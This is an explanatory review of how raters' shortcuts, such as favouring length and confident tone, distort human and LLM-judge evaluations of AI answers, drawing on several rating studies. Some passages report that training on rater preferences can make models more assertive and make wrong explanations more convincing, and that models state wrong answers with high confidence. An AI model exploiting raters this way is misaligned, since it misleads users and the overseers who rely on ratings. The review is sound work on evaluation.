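# How rater shortcuts distort human evaluations of AI outputs

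## What a human rating measures, and how shortcuts bias it

In human evaluation of AI, people called raters score, label or compare what an AI system produces, such as a chatbot's answers, summaries, translations or code. Researchers and developers depend on raters because nobody has a formula for qualities such as helpfulness or faithfulness to a source, and because existing automatic measures often match human judgement poorly. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (Gehrmann, Clark and Sellam, 2022) reviews some twenty years of research on evaluating machine-written text. It concludes that human evaluation remains essential, but that researchers too often treat it as the final truth about a system.

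One weakness of human ratings is that raters take shortcuts to save effort. Checking whether an answer is accurate can take half an hour, whereas anyone can see at a glance that it is long. A rater who judges accuracy by length is using a rater heuristic, a shortcut that uses an easily seen feature to judge a quality that is hard to check. The easily seen feature is called a surface cue. Common surface cues are length, bold text, bulleted lists, an assertive tone and the number of citations. When many raters share a heuristic, their errors are biased in the same direction, so adding more raters does not remove the bias.

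### How people collect ratings, and what they use them for

The most common format for human ratings is a score on a Likert scale, whose points might run from 1 ("never") to 5 ("always"). Gehrmann and colleagues cite a count in which 82 of 147 studies of generated text used such a scale. A yes/no label records whether an output has a particular fault. In a pairwise comparison, the rater sees two outputs for the same request and picks the better one. Chat products also collect a thumbs up or thumbs down from people as they use the product.

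Each rating format has drawbacks. Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, used five-point scores for the first two rounds of a small chatbot study because a yes/no label cannot describe an answer in which one of three quotations is off topic. Scoring took so much work that they switched to yes/no error reports in the third round. Choosing a format also does not define what the rater should judge. Gehrmann and colleagues report that 279 of 478 evaluation questions in published papers came without a definition of the criterion.

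Studies also differ in who does the rating. Some use crowd raters, who are either volunteer users or people recruited online and paid by the task. Volunteers vote on Compar:IA, a French government-backed site that shows two anonymous chatbot answers side by side. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed 137,293 of those votes. Other studies hire specialists. For *GDPval* (2025), an evaluation of AI models on economically valuable work, experts in the relevant occupation ranked unlabelled pieces of work by models and by human professionals. *GDPval* also tested an LLM judge, a language model trained to stand in for a human rater, which agreed with the experts 66% of the time.

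Human ratings inform several kinds of decision, and errors in the ratings carry over into each. Votes determine public rankings, and expert comparisons produce headline win rates against human professionals. Developers also train models on ratings. *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) used pairs drawn from raters' choices for preference tuning, which teaches a model to produce more of what raters picked. A company may also compare an average score or a fault rate with an escalation threshold, a level that triggers further review or stops a release.

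### Why raters take shortcuts

Careful rating is slow. Gehrmann and colleagues report that one protocol for checking the accuracy of generated texts took a rater 20 to 30 minutes and cost about US$30 per 300-word text. The expert comparisons in GDPval took over an hour each on average. Even simply choosing between two long answers to a difficult question took 419 seconds in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*. For *JudgmentBench* (2026), experts with a median of ten years' experience spent 242 hours on roughly 3,000 judgements, which the researchers valued at $48,500. The experts were advised to spend no more than 20 minutes on any one evaluation.

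Most budgets cannot cover that. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), crowd raters spent an average of 129 seconds marking errors in each generated text, at a cost of about $500 per thousand texts, or 50 cents each. At that pace, a rater who received the full 50 cents would earn about $14 an hour. Spending ten minutes on each text would cut that wage to $3 an hour, so paying by the task penalises raters who take the time to check.

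Oliveira and colleagues observed that, as tasks became denser, their evaluators relied more on surface cues and let well-formed but wrong answers pass. One chatbot answered a question about bus passengers' rights in 1,551 words where another used 386, and the researchers judged that the extra length brought no matching gain in quality. The study had only three evaluators, all academics in related fields, so it can't establish how common this behaviour is. Gehrmann and colleagues cite two other experiments with similar results. In one, crowd raters were more likely to judge a text by its form than by its content. In the other, crowd raters' scores for overall quality followed their scores for language much more closely than experts' scores did.

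Researchers routinely try to screen out careless raters. One method is the attention check, a planted item with an obvious answer, which a person who is not reading will probably get wrong. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) discarded 151 of 972 judgements for failed attention checks, incomplete pairs of answers and other irregularities. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) dropped every rating that took under ten seconds. It also displayed all answers in identical formatting, which removes formatting as a cue, although length and wording can still differ. Attention checks and minimum times help less against these remaining cues, since a rater who reads an answer attentively and then trusts it for its length will pass both.

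### A model of a single rating

A simple equation separates the things that go into a score:

rating = true quality + (weight of surface cue × amount of cue) + rater severity + random error

True quality is the score the output deserves on what the evaluation is meant to measure. The amount of cue is how much of a feature the output has, such as its word count. The weight is the average number of points raters give for each unit of the cue beyond what it merits. If raters add 0.1 points for every hundred words and one answer is 400 words longer than another, the longer answer gains 0.4 points. Rater severity is a rater's consistent tendency to score lower than others, and its value is negative for a harsh rater. Analysts can estimate it from a rater's scores on many outputs. Random error covers everything else, such as the effects of tiredness, distraction or a misclick.

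In *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) develop a more general version that treats each label as a true value plus an error, and splits the error into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the rater and situational noise. A surface cue belongs with the item because it is part of the output that every rater sees. Giving it a separate term is useful because developers can easily add more surface cues, unlike most kinds of difficulty.

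The important division is between random and systematic error. Random error scatters in both directions and shrinks in an average: quadruple the number of independent ratings and its typical size halves. Systematic error, or bias, leans one way and stays the same size however many ratings go into the average. Severity is systematic for one rater, but it does little harm to a comparison if the same raters score both systems. Subtracting one score from the other shows why:

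difference = difference in true quality + (weight × difference in cue) + difference in random error

One attraction of pairwise comparison is that the rater's severity cancels out, but the cue term does so only if both outputs carry the same amount of the cue.

### How raters can agree and still be wrong

Reliability is how closely repeated ratings of the same output agree. Validity is how well a rating reflects the quality the evaluation is meant to measure. *Measuring Validity and Reliability of Human Ratings*, from Unofficial Google Data Science, illustrates the difference with a bathroom scale. A scale that is always off by the same five pounds is reliable because its readings are consistent, but the error makes it less valid. Even a perfect scale is not a valid way to measure height.

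Reliability is the easier of the two to measure, because it needs only repeated ratings. The usual complication is chance. Suppose that two people each roll a die and answer "yes" only on a six: they will agree 72% of the time without looking at a single output. Cohen's kappa, a standard index, corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

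kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the dice, it is zero. Real raters do better, though often by less than one might hope. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days, without seeing their earlier choices, and preferred the same answer 68% of the time. The experts in GDPval agreed in 71% of cases. Experts can also fail to agree at all. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), an exploratory study, the average gap between two experts' scores for the same output was larger than the gap between the two kinds of system being compared. The researchers could not tell whether the cause was the rating form, a lack of training for the experts, real ambiguity or outputs of nearly equal quality.

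Researchers usually test the validity of ratings by comparing them with reference labels, which are judgements that experts reach by careful checking, though experts err too. Another method is to plant errors in the answers being rated. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) inserted one to three factual errors, such as a wrong name or date, into one answer of each pair, and three raters then compared the pairs. When they did not call a tie, they picked the answer without the planted errors about 77% of the time.

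High agreement among raters doesn't rule out this bias, and a shared shortcut can even raise agreement. For example, if the true quality of a set of outputs varies with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and raters' random error has a standard deviation of 1, two raters' scores will correlate at 0.20. If all the raters also reward a cue that is unrelated to quality and moves scores with a standard deviation of 0.5, their scores will correlate at 0.33, because they now have two things in common. An evaluator who looked only at agreement would conclude that the ratings had improved, even though the correlation between a single rating and true quality falls from 0.45 to 0.41. Averaging over a very large panel would bring that correlation close to 1 without the cue, but no higher than 0.71 with it.

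The same problem arises when researchers treat consensus as the truth. Chew and colleagues fitted their model to four people's judgments of whether one sentence followed from the other in 500 pairs, and counted a label as an error if it differed from the consensus. The odds of such an error were about nine times higher on ambiguous items, which is good evidence that errors have structure. But a bias shared by all four raters would have shifted the consensus too, so the labels it affected would not have been counted as errors.

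### More ratings, and more certainty about the wrong ranking

Suppose system A has a true quality of 3.9 on a five-point scale and system B has 3.7, but raters give only B an extra 0.4 points for its writing style. The same raters score both systems, so their severity doesn't affect the comparison, and random error has a standard deviation of 1. B's expected score is 3.7 + 0.4 = 4.1, which is 0.2 higher than A's 3.9 even though B is the worse system.

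Whether a study shows this lead depends on how many ratings it collects. With n ratings of each system, the standard error of the gap (the typical distance between the measured gap and the expected one) is the square root of 2/n.

| Ratings per system | Standard error of the gap | Studies in which A comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.45 | about 33% |
| 100 | 0.14 | about 8% |
| 1,000 | 0.045 | about 4 in a million |
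| 10,000 | 0.014 | practically none |

A small study ranks the two systems correctly a third of the time, by luck, and a large one almost never does. With 10,000 ratings of each system, a typical study would give a 95% confidence interval of 0.17 to 0.23 points for B's lead, which would be statistically significant by any ordinary test. But the interval accounts only for random error. Without the style bonus, 100 ratings of each system would have put A ahead in about 92% of studies, so in this example the money for the other 9,900 ratings per system would have been better spent on finding out what the raters were rewarding.

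### When a surface cue is also a merit

The example so far treats B's 0.4 points as undeserved, but that is often the hardest thing to establish. A longer answer may cover a case that the shorter one leaves out, and a list may make instructions easier to follow. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026), a study of how users informally test language models, lists clarity among the qualities users look for and includes formatting in its definition of clarity.

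Votes alone cannot show whether longer answers win because they contain more substance or because raters favor length. On Compar:IA, Zilinskas and colleagues found that longer answers had somewhat better odds of winning, even after controlling for formatting, language and the model that wrote each answer. The association between length and winning was several times stronger among short answers than among long ones. This would happen if the first additional sentences supplied missing substance and later ones were mostly padding, but it might also happen if raters simply dislike terse answers. The researchers warn that controlling for length can remove real quality along with the bias. Adjusting the ranking for formatting did not bring it detectably closer to the models' results on seven capability benchmarks, but each comparison covered only 10 to 38 models. They recommend experiments that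 vary the presentation and hold the content fixed.

In the worked example, if more than 0.2 of B's 0.4 points reflect a real advantage, such as greater completeness, then B's true quality is above 3.9 and the raters ranked the systems correctly. If the evaluation concerns only factual accuracy, completeness does not count and all 0.4 points are bias, even though the ratings are the same. A vote for length can be a valid measurement in an arena presented only as a record of which answer people prefer, but a developer cannot treat that vote as evidence of accuracy.

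On some tasks, raters may also legitimately hold different standards, as when two people disagree about whether "You're being ridiculous" is offensive. Chew and colleagues show that the apparent source of error depends on which standard is used. When they treated the consensus as correct, differences between items accounted for more of the error than differences between raters (standard deviations of 0.74 and 0.30 on the model's scale). When they counted as errors only the labels that raters themselves rejected on review two months later, differences between raters accounted for more (1.19, compared with 0.05 for items), although the people and the sentences were the same.

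## Confident wording and missed factual errors

Raters may rely on surface cues such as an assertive tone instead of checking the facts. People who know a subject often sound sure of it, but a language model can sound authoritative whether or not its facts are right. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023; presented at ICLR 2024) reports two experiments on how far this misleads raters. The experiments used models from 2023, including two versions of Cohere's Command, the open models Falcon 40B and MPT 30B and, in the second experiment only, Llama 2 13B Chat. Error rates for these models are no guide to current systems, but the findings about raters may still hold. Several experiments from 2025 and 2026 provide evidence on whether they do.

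### What an overall score leaves out

In the first experiment, the researchers tested which faults lower an overall score. The 900 outputs included the models' news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, along with the reference texts that came with each dataset. One group of crowd raters marked each output yes or no for ten error types: harmful content, poor fluency, claims beyond a chatbot's scope, repetition, refusal of a reasonable request, wrong formatting, irrelevance, factual error, inconsistency with the request and self-contradiction. A separate group scored the same outputs from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important.

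To connect the two sets of ratings, Hosking and colleagues fitted a model of this form:

predicted score = baseline − (refusal weight × refusal present) − (factual error weight × factual error present) − …

Each weight estimates how many points an output loses when it contains that error and the other errors stay the same. An ordinary regression picks the weights that bring its predictions closest to the real scores. The researchers used a Lasso regression, which adds a penalty proportional to the total size of the weights. The penalty shrinks every weight and sets a weight to zero if its error type explains too little of the variation in scores.

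Six of the ten error types kept a nonzero weight. Refusals had the largest, while factual errors and inconsistencies with the request had much smaller ones. Lasso's penalty shrinks the weights of rare errors most. In the standard version, with the researchers' penalty setting of 0.01 and error types that occur independently, an error present in 1% of outputs drops out unless it lowers the rating by about a full point. The four types that dropped out were also the rarest, so their zero weights show little about what raters value. But rarity can't explain why factual errors had a smaller weight than refusals, because raters marked factual errors in about 6% of outputs and refusals in about 2%, so the penalty shrank the refusal weight more.

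The low weight could mean that raters do not mind factual errors or that they do not notice them. The instructions for marking errors were to check facts on Wikipedia or Google, and the job paid £0.60 for each pair of outputs. Median pay came to over £13 an hour, so a typical rater probably spent less than three minutes reading two outputs and answering twenty yes/no questions, which left little time for searching.

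### How tone changed the error count

In the second experiment, Hosking and colleagues varied the tone of the outputs by giving the models instructions that the raters never saw. In one version, they told the model to answer cautiously and uncertainly, as if it did not know the topic. In another, they told it to be authoritative and persuasive. Two more versions called for simple or complex language, and a fifth had no such instruction. Separate groups of raters scored the quality of the resulting 1,500 outputs, marked their errors, and rated their assertiveness and complexity.

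The instructions might also have changed how often the models were wrong. The authors therefore labelled 300 examples for each error type themselves, as an estimate of the true error rates. They left refusals out of the main results, because the cautious instruction had raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%. The appendix gives these rates for the remaining outputs:

| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: authors | Inconsistent with request: crowd | Inconsistent with request: authors |
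|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex language | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The crowd found fewer factual errors than the authors did in every version. The shortfall was about 5 percentage points for cautious outputs, 16 for outputs without an instruction and 22 for assertive ones. By the crowd's labels, the assertive outputs were the most accurate of the five versions, but the authors found factual errors in them about twice as often as in the cautious ones.

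These figures give an upper bound on the crowd's sensitivity, the share of faulty outputs that raters mark as faulty. Raters caught at most 57% of the faulty cautious outputs, 21% of those without an instruction and 9% of the assertive ones, assuming that every output they marked contained a factual error.

Complex language had no comparable effect. Crowd raters flagged factual errors at nearly the same rate in simple and complex outputs, and the authors found fewer errors in the complex ones. Complex language may impress raters in other ways, but this experiment gives no evidence that it hides factual errors.

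Responses rated as more assertive also tended to get higher overall scores, with a correlation of 0.68, compared with 0.53 for complexity. Hosking and colleagues note that the direction of causation is unclear, since good answers may strike people as more assertive. The rating form also listed the quality as "Persuasiveness" and asked how assertive and persuasive each response was, so a well-argued answer could score highly on it without sounding especially confident.

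If raters reward assertiveness, training on their choices could make models more assertive. Llama 2, which its developers had trained with reinforcement learning to score well on human preferences, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same level of quality. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence, because the models also differed in other ways.

### What the quality checks could not detect

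The raters did well on the experiments' quality controls. As an attention check, the researchers paired some outputs with an answer the same model had written for a different request, and raters scored the mismatched answer lower more than 97% of the time. This is good evidence that they were reading the answers, but, as with length, a rater can read a false answer closely and still believe it.

The researchers also collected five sets of labels for 200 pairs of outputs to measure agreement. Cohen's kappa, the index described earlier, behaves oddly when a fault is rare. If nearly every label is "no", chance agreement is already close to 100%, and a few disagreements can pull kappa down to almost nothing. Hosking and colleagues used Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. For yes/no labels, the formula is:

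AC1 = (observed agreement − C) / (1 − C), where C = 2 × p × (1 − p)

Here p is the share of labels that are "yes". AC1 ranged from 0.64 for factual errors to 0.94 for refusals, which the researchers describe as good agreement. On its own, an AC1 of 0.64 can't rule out guessing, because two people who each marked a random 16% of outputs as wrong would agree 73% of the time and reach an AC1 of 0.63. However, the attention check makes it unlikely that these raters were guessing.

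Higher agreement would not have exposed the bias either. If two raters marked outputs independently at the rates in the table, they would agree on 87% of the cautious outputs, where the crowd marked 7.1%, and on 96% of the assertive ones, where it marked 2.2%. Agreement rises because both raters leave nearly every output unmarked, including most of the false answers. Attention checks and agreement statistics contain no information about which answers are true, so they can't detect an error that most raters accept.

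An answer to the wrong request deserves a bad mark for relevance, but its statements may still be true, and the instructions told raters to judge facts regardless of the request. Raters nevertheless marked the mismatched answers as factually wrong and self-contradictory more often. Psychologists call this a halo effect, in which an overall impression of something affects judgements of its separate qualities. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters formed a quick opinion of each answer and then saw errors in the ones they disliked.

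Misunderstood instructions, rather than a halo effect, may explain part of this. If a request concerns a kettle and the answer describes a tent, a rater may take the description as a false statement about the kettle. This explains the extra marks for self-contradiction less well, since an answer about a tent can be consistent with itself.

A halo could also explain some of the effect of tone. Cautious answers received the lowest quality scores of any version. The crowd also marked more factual errors in them than in the answers without an instruction, although the authors found fewer.

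### How far the second experiment supports its conclusion

The comparison depends on the authors' own labels. They had a hypothesis about assertive answers and could recognise the tone, so they may have searched those answers harder for mistakes. They concede that their labels are not strictly unbiased. They may also have applied a stricter standard than the crowd. They marked repetition in 10.5% of assertive outputs and the crowd in only 1.2%, though spotting a repeated phrase requires no outside source. But a stricter standard would widen the gap in every version, so it would not by itself explain why the crowd found more than half as many factual errors as the authors in cautious outputs and less than a tenth as many in assertive ones.

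A second difficulty is that the instructions changed the content as well as the tone. Cautious outputs tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. The authors' labels correct for the number of faulty outputs, but the kind of error may have changed too. A model instructed to sound authoritative might invent precise details, which are harder to recognise as false than vague mistakes. In that case raters would miss more errors even if they ignored the tone.

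The samples were also small. The reported percentages correspond to 6 faulty outputs among 48 cautious ones, 12 among 59 without an instruction and 14 among 57 assertive ones. The crowd's shortfall was 17 points larger for assertive outputs than for cautious ones, with a rough 95% confidence interval of 2 to 32 points. The difference between assertive outputs and those without an instruction was 6 points and could easily be chance. The experiment is therefore much stronger evidence that caution reduces the shortfall than that added assertiveness increases it beyond the level for an ordinary chatbot tone.

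Part of the shortfall comes from how the researchers combined the labels. Each output had four labels, and the majority decided, with a tie counting as half an error. If each rater has a 30% chance of catching an error, this rule records only 22% of errors on average, because a rater who looked up the fact is often outvoted. If the chance is 15%, it records 6%. Halving each rater's chance of catching an error thus cuts the recorded rate by more than two thirds, so tone may affect a single rater less than the table suggests.

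The most important gap is that the totals do not separate correct marks from false alarms. The crowd marked 7.1% of cautious outputs as factually wrong. Raters could have reached that figure by catching 57% of the errors, or by catching only 9%, as in the assertive outputs, and wrongly marking about 7% of the sound ones. Caution helps raters find mistakes in the first case, but in the second it makes them more suspicious in general. Training a model to hedge would then lower its ratings without improving error detection.

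### Experiments from 2025 and 2026

Most later experiments have found that people trust an answer more when it seems confident. There is weaker evidence that signs of doubt help people find errors.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem of changing content by writing the answers themselves. In June 2025 they showed 5,151 American adults a screenshot of one correct or incorrect chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking a blood pressure drug. About 4,100 of the participants also saw a randomly assigned indicator of high or low confidence. Participants rated accuracy at an average of 3.77 out of 5 with high confidence and 3.62 with low confidence. Correct and incorrect answers received the same two averages, so the random indicator affected ratings about as much as correctness did.

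Both effects are small, roughly a sixth of a standard deviation. The indicator's effect did not differ significantly between right and wrong answers, which fits the second account above, in which low confidence made people more doubtful in general but no better at telling truth from error. One limitation is that three of the four indicators were labels or percentages displayed beneath the answer. Only the fourth changed the wording, and it also came with source icons.

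The effect of hedges may also depend on where they appear. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a joint task in which people decided at each turn whether to accept what an AI partner had done. In one version, the researchers hedged exactly the 36 wrong turns, and people accepted the correct turns about as often as without hedges (74% versus 79%, not a significant difference). In another, the hedges followed the model's own uncertainty and appeared on 29 wrong turns and 13 correct ones. Acceptance fell by 16 percentage points on the hedged wrong turns and by 18 points on correct turns overall, but neither change was statistically significant.

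Models' hedges are a poor guide to their errors. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) reports that models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers and 11.1% of their right ones, and that 40.2% of their unhedged answers were wrong. Hedging scored 0.56 as a way to tell wrong answers from right ones, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Asking models to rate their confidence numerically does not solve this. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), which tested models from six laboratories, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the models gave 72% of their wrong answers a confidence of 80 or more out of 100.

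Few of those unhedged mistakes were emphatic. In *Wrong with Confidence*, only 2.1% of wrong answers took an openly assertive tone. But a plain statement may be enough to make people rely on an answer. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) gave bilingual participants hard geography questions with only the opening words of a model's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants then chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on strongly worded openings about 65% of the time and less on hedged ones. They tended to rely even more on plain openings such as "The answer is". Because participants never saw the rest of the answer, the wording alone must have produced these differences. For the same reason, the study probably overstates how much wording matters to raters who can read and judge a full answer.

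Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found instead that tone had little influence on how 115 people judged 15 short medical conversations with a chatbot. However, the participants apparently did not notice the intended difference in confidence. On a seven-point scale for how confident the chatbot sounded, they rated the "confident" answers 4.9 on average and the "tentative" ones 5.0. One of the "tentative" answers said that a symptom was "probably just eye strain or dehydration", which many people would find reassuring. The study therefore shows that "probably" may fail to convey doubt, but it can't show how doubt affects people's judgments when they do notice it.

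The answers that Denecke and Gabarron had classed as accurate averaged 5.4 for how confident they sounded, and the inaccurate ones 4.0, regardless of the intended tone. This suggests that some of the 0.68 correlation between assertiveness and quality came from a reverse halo effect, in which raters heard more confidence in answers they already liked. The evidence is weak because the two researchers judged accuracy without a clinician and every participant saw the conversations in the same order.

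Tone is also hard to separate from general polish. In *Lost Before Translation* (2026), AI systems repeatedly passed on and rewrote two texts about artificial sweeteners, one hedged and one assertive. Readers rated both texts 0.5 to 1 point more credible on a seven-point scale after the rewriting. The increase for the already assertive text suggests that something besides certainty contributed.

Such polish may come partly from training on human preferences. In *Justified or Just Convincing?*, Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) measured how well a model's explanations let a reader judge whether its answer is correct. They gave LLM judges explanations for wrong answers to school arithmetic problems, using only wrong answers the judges had accepted without an explanation. The judges correctly rejected 72% of such answers when the explanations came from an early version of one small model, and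 60% when they came from the version after preference training. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the training made explanations for wrong answers more fluent and so removed clues. They also found that matching the wording to the model's actual confidence did not help judges catch errors, but adding information from an outside fact check did.

Those results come from LLM judges, which the researchers compared with 19 students on harder mathematics problems. The judges agreed moderately well with the students (kappa of about 0.5). The students were right 84% of the time without an explanation and 81% with one.

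There is still little direct evidence about expressed confidence. A systematic review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, found only three papers that had manipulated it, with an average of 151 participants. Most newer experiments also study users who judge one or a few answers, not paid raters instructed to check facts. Hosking and colleagues' study, which used crowd raters, is still the closest match to how developers collect ratings.

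Hosking and colleagues suggest using trained and incentivised raters as a partial remedy, but money alone may not be enough. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people correcting labels proposed by an AI system showed a weak tendency to report fewer errors, which saved them work, and extra pay for the best performers made no meaningful difference. Asking raters about specific errors may help more. When Hosking and colleagues had raters check for the listed errors before giving an overall score, the scores followed those errors more closely than the scores of raters who had not seen the list. But that comparison covers only the errors that raters noticed. To count the ones they miss, an evaluator needs answers with known errors, either found by an expert or inserted on purpose.

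## Wrong answers against short answers: crowd raters, experts and LLM judges

Researchers can plant errors in answers to measure how heavily raters penalise factual mistakes compared with other faults. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) collected comparisons of answers that had factual errors, poor English or only half the usual length. Crowd raters ranked full-length answers with several major factual errors above correct answers of half the length. Better-educated raters ranked the short, correct answers higher. The two LLM judges, GPT-4 and Claude-1, also showed biases. The study appeared at the COLING conference in January 2025, but these models date from 2023.

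### Twelve versions of each answer

Wu and Aji took 40 general questions from a public set of 80. They left out mathematics, coding and estimation, which require expertise, and creative writing and role play, where judgements depend on taste. GPT-4 then wrote twelve answers to each question. Six were about 100 words long: a correct answer, one with a single minor factual error, one with about three minor errors, one with about three major errors, one with correct facts but spelling mistakes, and one with correct facts but serious grammatical mistakes. The other six repeated these versions at about 50 words. Wu and Aji checked every answer and edited those where GPT-4 had not followed the instructions.

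The major errors were often absurd. One answer about coping with stress recommended ten cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga. Minor errors were subtler. For example, an answer might name an invented meditation teacher.

The study paired every version with every other version in both left-right orders, which gave 12 × 11 × 40 = 5,280 comparisons. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 American crowd raters with strong records judged about 14 comparisons each, so each comparison received a single crowd verdict. The form blocked submission for the first 20 seconds, but reading two 100-word answers takes about 50 seconds at an ordinary speed. Twenty experts judged a sample of 200 comparisons, spending about two minutes on each. They were experts only in a loose sense, since each had at least a master's degree from an English-speaking country but did not necessarily know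 anything about the topics. All the judges could call a tie.

The researchers turned the verdicts into Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player gains points for a win and loses them for a defeat, with larger changes after surprising results. The gap between two ratings predicts how often one side wins, if a tie counts as half a win:

expected score of A = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

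A lead of 100 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of 64%. Elo ratings depend on the order in which the games are processed, so Wu and Aji averaged them over 10,000 random orders. *Am-ELO* instead proposes estimating all the ratings together and allowing for differences in ability between raters.

### What each group penalised

The table gives the Elo rating of the 100-word version of each answer, followed by that of the 50-word version.

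| Answer | Crowd | Experts | GPT-4 | Claude-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1091 / 970 | 1162 / 1029 | 1482 / 1096 | 1320 / 1052 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 / 1002 | 1137 / 964 | 1415 / 988 | 1265 / 997 |
| Several minor factual errors | 1032 / 952 | 1024 / 873 | 1206 / 851 | 1182 / 891 |
| Several major factual errors | 1025 / 937 | 892 / 832 | 861 / 710 | 979 / 782 |
| Spelling mistakes | 1041 / 941 | 1138 / 986 | 1213 / 824 | 1126 / 841 |
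| Grammatical mistakes | 1015 / 921 | 1108 / 855 | 771 / 582 | 904 / 662 |

Halving the length of a correct answer lowered its Elo rating by 121 points among crowd raters, while several major errors lowered it by only 66. By the Elo formula, a full-length answer with major errors would score about 58% against a short correct one. Among experts, halving the length lowered the rating by 133 points and major errors by 270, so the short correct answer would score about 69% against the one with major errors.

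Both LLM judges also penalised major errors more than brevity, but they penalised bad grammar most. GPT-4 took 711 points off a full-length answer for grammatical mistakes and 621 for major factual errors. It would therefore tend to prefer a fluent answer with a major factual error, such as recommending ten cups of coffee, to an accurate one with grammatical mistakes.

Wu and Aji conclude that raters penalized factual errors less than brevity or bad grammar. This holds for a single minor error but is too broad for major ones. The crowd's ratings for major errors and grammatical mistakes differ by only 10 points, which could easily be chance, and the experts clearly preferred the ungrammatical answers. All four groups did rate a full-length answer with one minor error above both the short correct answer and the full-length ungrammatical one. That preference is easier to defend, because a reader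 may reasonably value more advice over the absence of one invented name.

Matching each of the six versions without factual errors against each of the six with them gives 36 pairs. The crowd, GPT-4 and Claude-1 each rated the version with factual errors higher in 19 pairs, about as often as if they had chosen at random. The experts did so in 9.

The human ratings covered a narrower range than the LLM judges' ratings, and people declared more ties. Wu and Aji describe people as indecisive. Careless clicking would also narrow the range, because it adds random error that pulls all the ratings towards each other. But it can't explain why the crowd marked answers down more for being short than for containing major errors. A lack of time for research can't fully explain this either, since raters could doubt "Floga" without looking it up. Some raters probably skimmed both answers and picked the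 fuller one.

Part of the experts' narrow range comes from the method. Every rating starts at 1,000, and each version appeared in about 33 expert comparisons, compared with 880 for the crowd. A rough calculation suggests that 33 comparisons move a rating about three quarters of the way to its eventual level. The small sample also leaves a standard error of roughly 55 points on the gap between two expert ratings. The 54-point penalty for bad grammar could therefore easily be due to chance, though the 270-point penalty for major errors is very unlikely to be.

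All the groups favoured longer answers. Wu and Aji found that GPT-4 chose the longer answer most often and the experts least often. In the Elo ratings, however, the experts showed a stronger preference for length than the crowd did. Halving the length lowered ratings by an average of 93 points with the crowd, 154 with the experts and 316 with GPT-4. Some of this preference was legitimate, because the instructions listed the level of detail as a criterion.

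The groups differed more in how they responded to worse errors. Experts and LLM judges lowered their ratings steadily as the errors became more serious, but the crowd gave almost the same ratings to answers with several minor errors and answers with several major ones. GPT-4 sometimes pointed out an answer's errors in its written explanation and still chose that answer over a shorter correct one.

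### Separate ratings for accuracy, helpfulness and language

As a remedy, Wu and Aji replaced the single verdict with three. Judges picked the better answer separately for accuracy (factual correctness and logical consistency), helpfulness (relevance and depth) and language (such as clarity, grammar and tone). Each quality had its own Elo ranking, so a long answer could win on helpfulness without winning on accuracy.

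This worked well for GPT-4. In the single ranking, it had put the short correct answer 110 points below the full-length answer with several minor errors, but in the accuracy ranking it put the short answer 165 points above it. GPT-4 now preferred the version with factual errors in 5 of the 36 pairs described above, down from 19.

The crowd's accuracy ranking shows little sign of fact-checking. Full-length correct answers received 1,056 points, short correct answers 963, and short answers with several major errors 955. Even when the question was about accuracy, being short lowered a correct answer's score by 93 points, while major errors lowered a short answer's score by 8. Wu and Aji report no significant improvement for crowd raters.

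This is probably because separate ratings change how much a known error counts but do not help raters find errors. GPT-4 had detected some of the errors but gave more weight to length, so a separate accuracy question could correct its ranking. A crowd rater who has not noticed an error cannot lower the accuracy score for it, and may base that score on a general impression of the answer. Hosking and colleagues' list of error types had the same limitation. Experts gained less from the change because their overall verdicts already followed the facts fairly closely.

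The format may also have affected the results. People answered all three questions on one screen, whereas GPT-4 received a separate request for each. When Wu and Aji put the three questions to GPT-4 in a single request, it did less well. It preferred the version with factual errors in 13 of the 36 pairs and again rated an answer with one minor error above a short correct answer. The crowd might have done better if accuracy had been a separate task, but Wu and Aji did not test this.

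Separate requests did not remove the halo effect from GPT-4's ratings either. For language alone, it gave correct full-length answers 1,415 points and those with major factual errors 995, although the planted errors were in the facts, not the English. Some of the gap may be fair, since absurd advice can also make a text less coherent.

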